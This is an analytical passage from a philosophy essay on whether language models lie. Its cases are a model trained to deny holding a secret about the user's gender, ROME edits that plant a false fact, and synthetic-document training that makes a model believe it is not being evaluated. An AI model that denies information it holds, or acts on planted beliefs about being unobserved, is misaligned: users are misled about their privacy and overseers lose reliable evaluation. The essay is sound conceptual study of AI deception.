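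Cooney and colleagues' model with a secret about the user's gender is the clearest case of lying. But its denial, "I don't have any information about your gender", may be literally true, because the model's belief comes from its training and not from anything the user has revealed. Like Sartre's prisoner, the model would then be lying with a true statement. Carson's definition requires a lie to be false, which would exclude this one, although he is prepared to drop that requirement. It is less certain that the model intends to deceive, since it may only be following a learned rule about what to deny.

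### Does a retained truth make the answer a lie?

The best argument that an edited model is lying is that the definitions of lying require the speaker to believe the statement is false, but don't require this belief to affect the speaker's words. A salesman who reads out a script he knows to be untrue is lying, even if he would have read it whatever he believed. So if an edited model still believes that Curie discovered radium and not krypton, its answer "krypton" would be a lie even though the edit produced it.

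The best reply is that if a model stores information but doesn't consult it when answering, that information is not a belief that the answer contradicts. Course slides from Sorbonne Université describe Schwitzgebel's example of a student who learns that the philosopher Mengzi debated Gaozi in a certain passage, then forgets it over several decades. Some trace may remain in memory, but if the former student sincerely claims not to know the fact and typically can't recall it, Schwitzgebel finds it hard to say that the belief is still there. The salesman is different because his belief shows in other ways, such as his unwillingness to buy the product himself.

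This reply works if radium plays no part in anything the edited model does. It is less convincing if the model uses radium to explain why Curie's notebooks are radioactive but still says "krypton" when asked what she discovered. Similarly, someone who knows that a meeting has moved to Thursday may still say "Tuesday" out of habit. This is a slip rather than a lie, because the person isn't aware of the error while speaking. Cooney and colleagues exclude such slips by requiring that a model know it is lying in the context of the answer.

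Retaining the truth is also not enough to make a false answer a lie, because a model could represent Curie as the discoverer of both elements. "Krypton" would then be a mistake, even though the model still represented the original fact. This is less of a problem for questions with only one possible answer, such as where a person was born, but the model would still have to recognise that the two answers conflict.

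To show that "krypton" is a lie, researchers would therefore need to find that the model represents the answer as false while giving it, and that this representation guides its behaviour as a belief would. Published work on ROME establishes neither, and most of it shows only that the original answer can be recovered. For ROME edits, the reply is stronger than the argument until such evidence exists. The argument does succeed for the model with a secret, because its reasoning contains the contrary belief just before the denial.

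### Is the person who made the edit the deceiver?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying, people can lie through things that are not persons, for example by entering false answers at a cash machine, and can lie to a general audience by publishing a false report. Someone who edits a model to say "krypton" and releases it so that users will believe that answer meets much the same conditions, whether or not the model believes anything. A researcher who makes the same edit for an experiment, with no users to mislead, does not meet them. Someone who tries to correct an outdated fact and gets it wrong has made an honest mistake, which the model then repeats.

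The editor is closer to telling the lie when the edit specifies the words, as when an editor using ROME chooses "krypton" in advance. An SDF model can produce statements that nobody planned. Slocum and colleagues' model, for example, estimated tuition income at $66 million based on fictional research. If the people who trained such a model wanted to mislead its users, they have deceived anyone who relies on the figure, but it would be odd to say that they stated it.

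Developers who train a model to say "I don't know" about private information may not be deceiving anyone. When a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", and both understand this to mean that she won't see visitors, the servant is not lying on the traditional definition. "I don't know" could work in the same way if users understood it to mean that the model won't provide the information. Without that understanding, users would reasonably conclude that the information is gone, and anyone relying on this to protect their privacy could be badly misled.

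In SDF, the model may be the first to be deceived. Researchers who want a model to believe it isn't being evaluated write documents they know are false and intend the model to accept them. This isn't lying under the traditional definition, which excludes statements to anyone the speaker believes isn't a person. The encyclopedia gives robots as one example, though some philosophers think people can lie to robots too. On either view, if the training works, the model is like someone who honestly repeats what a liar told them. But a model can still be lying when its trainers are responsible for what it says. The model with a secret was also trained to deny it, and its denial is still a lie, just as a person who lies on someone else's orders is still lying.
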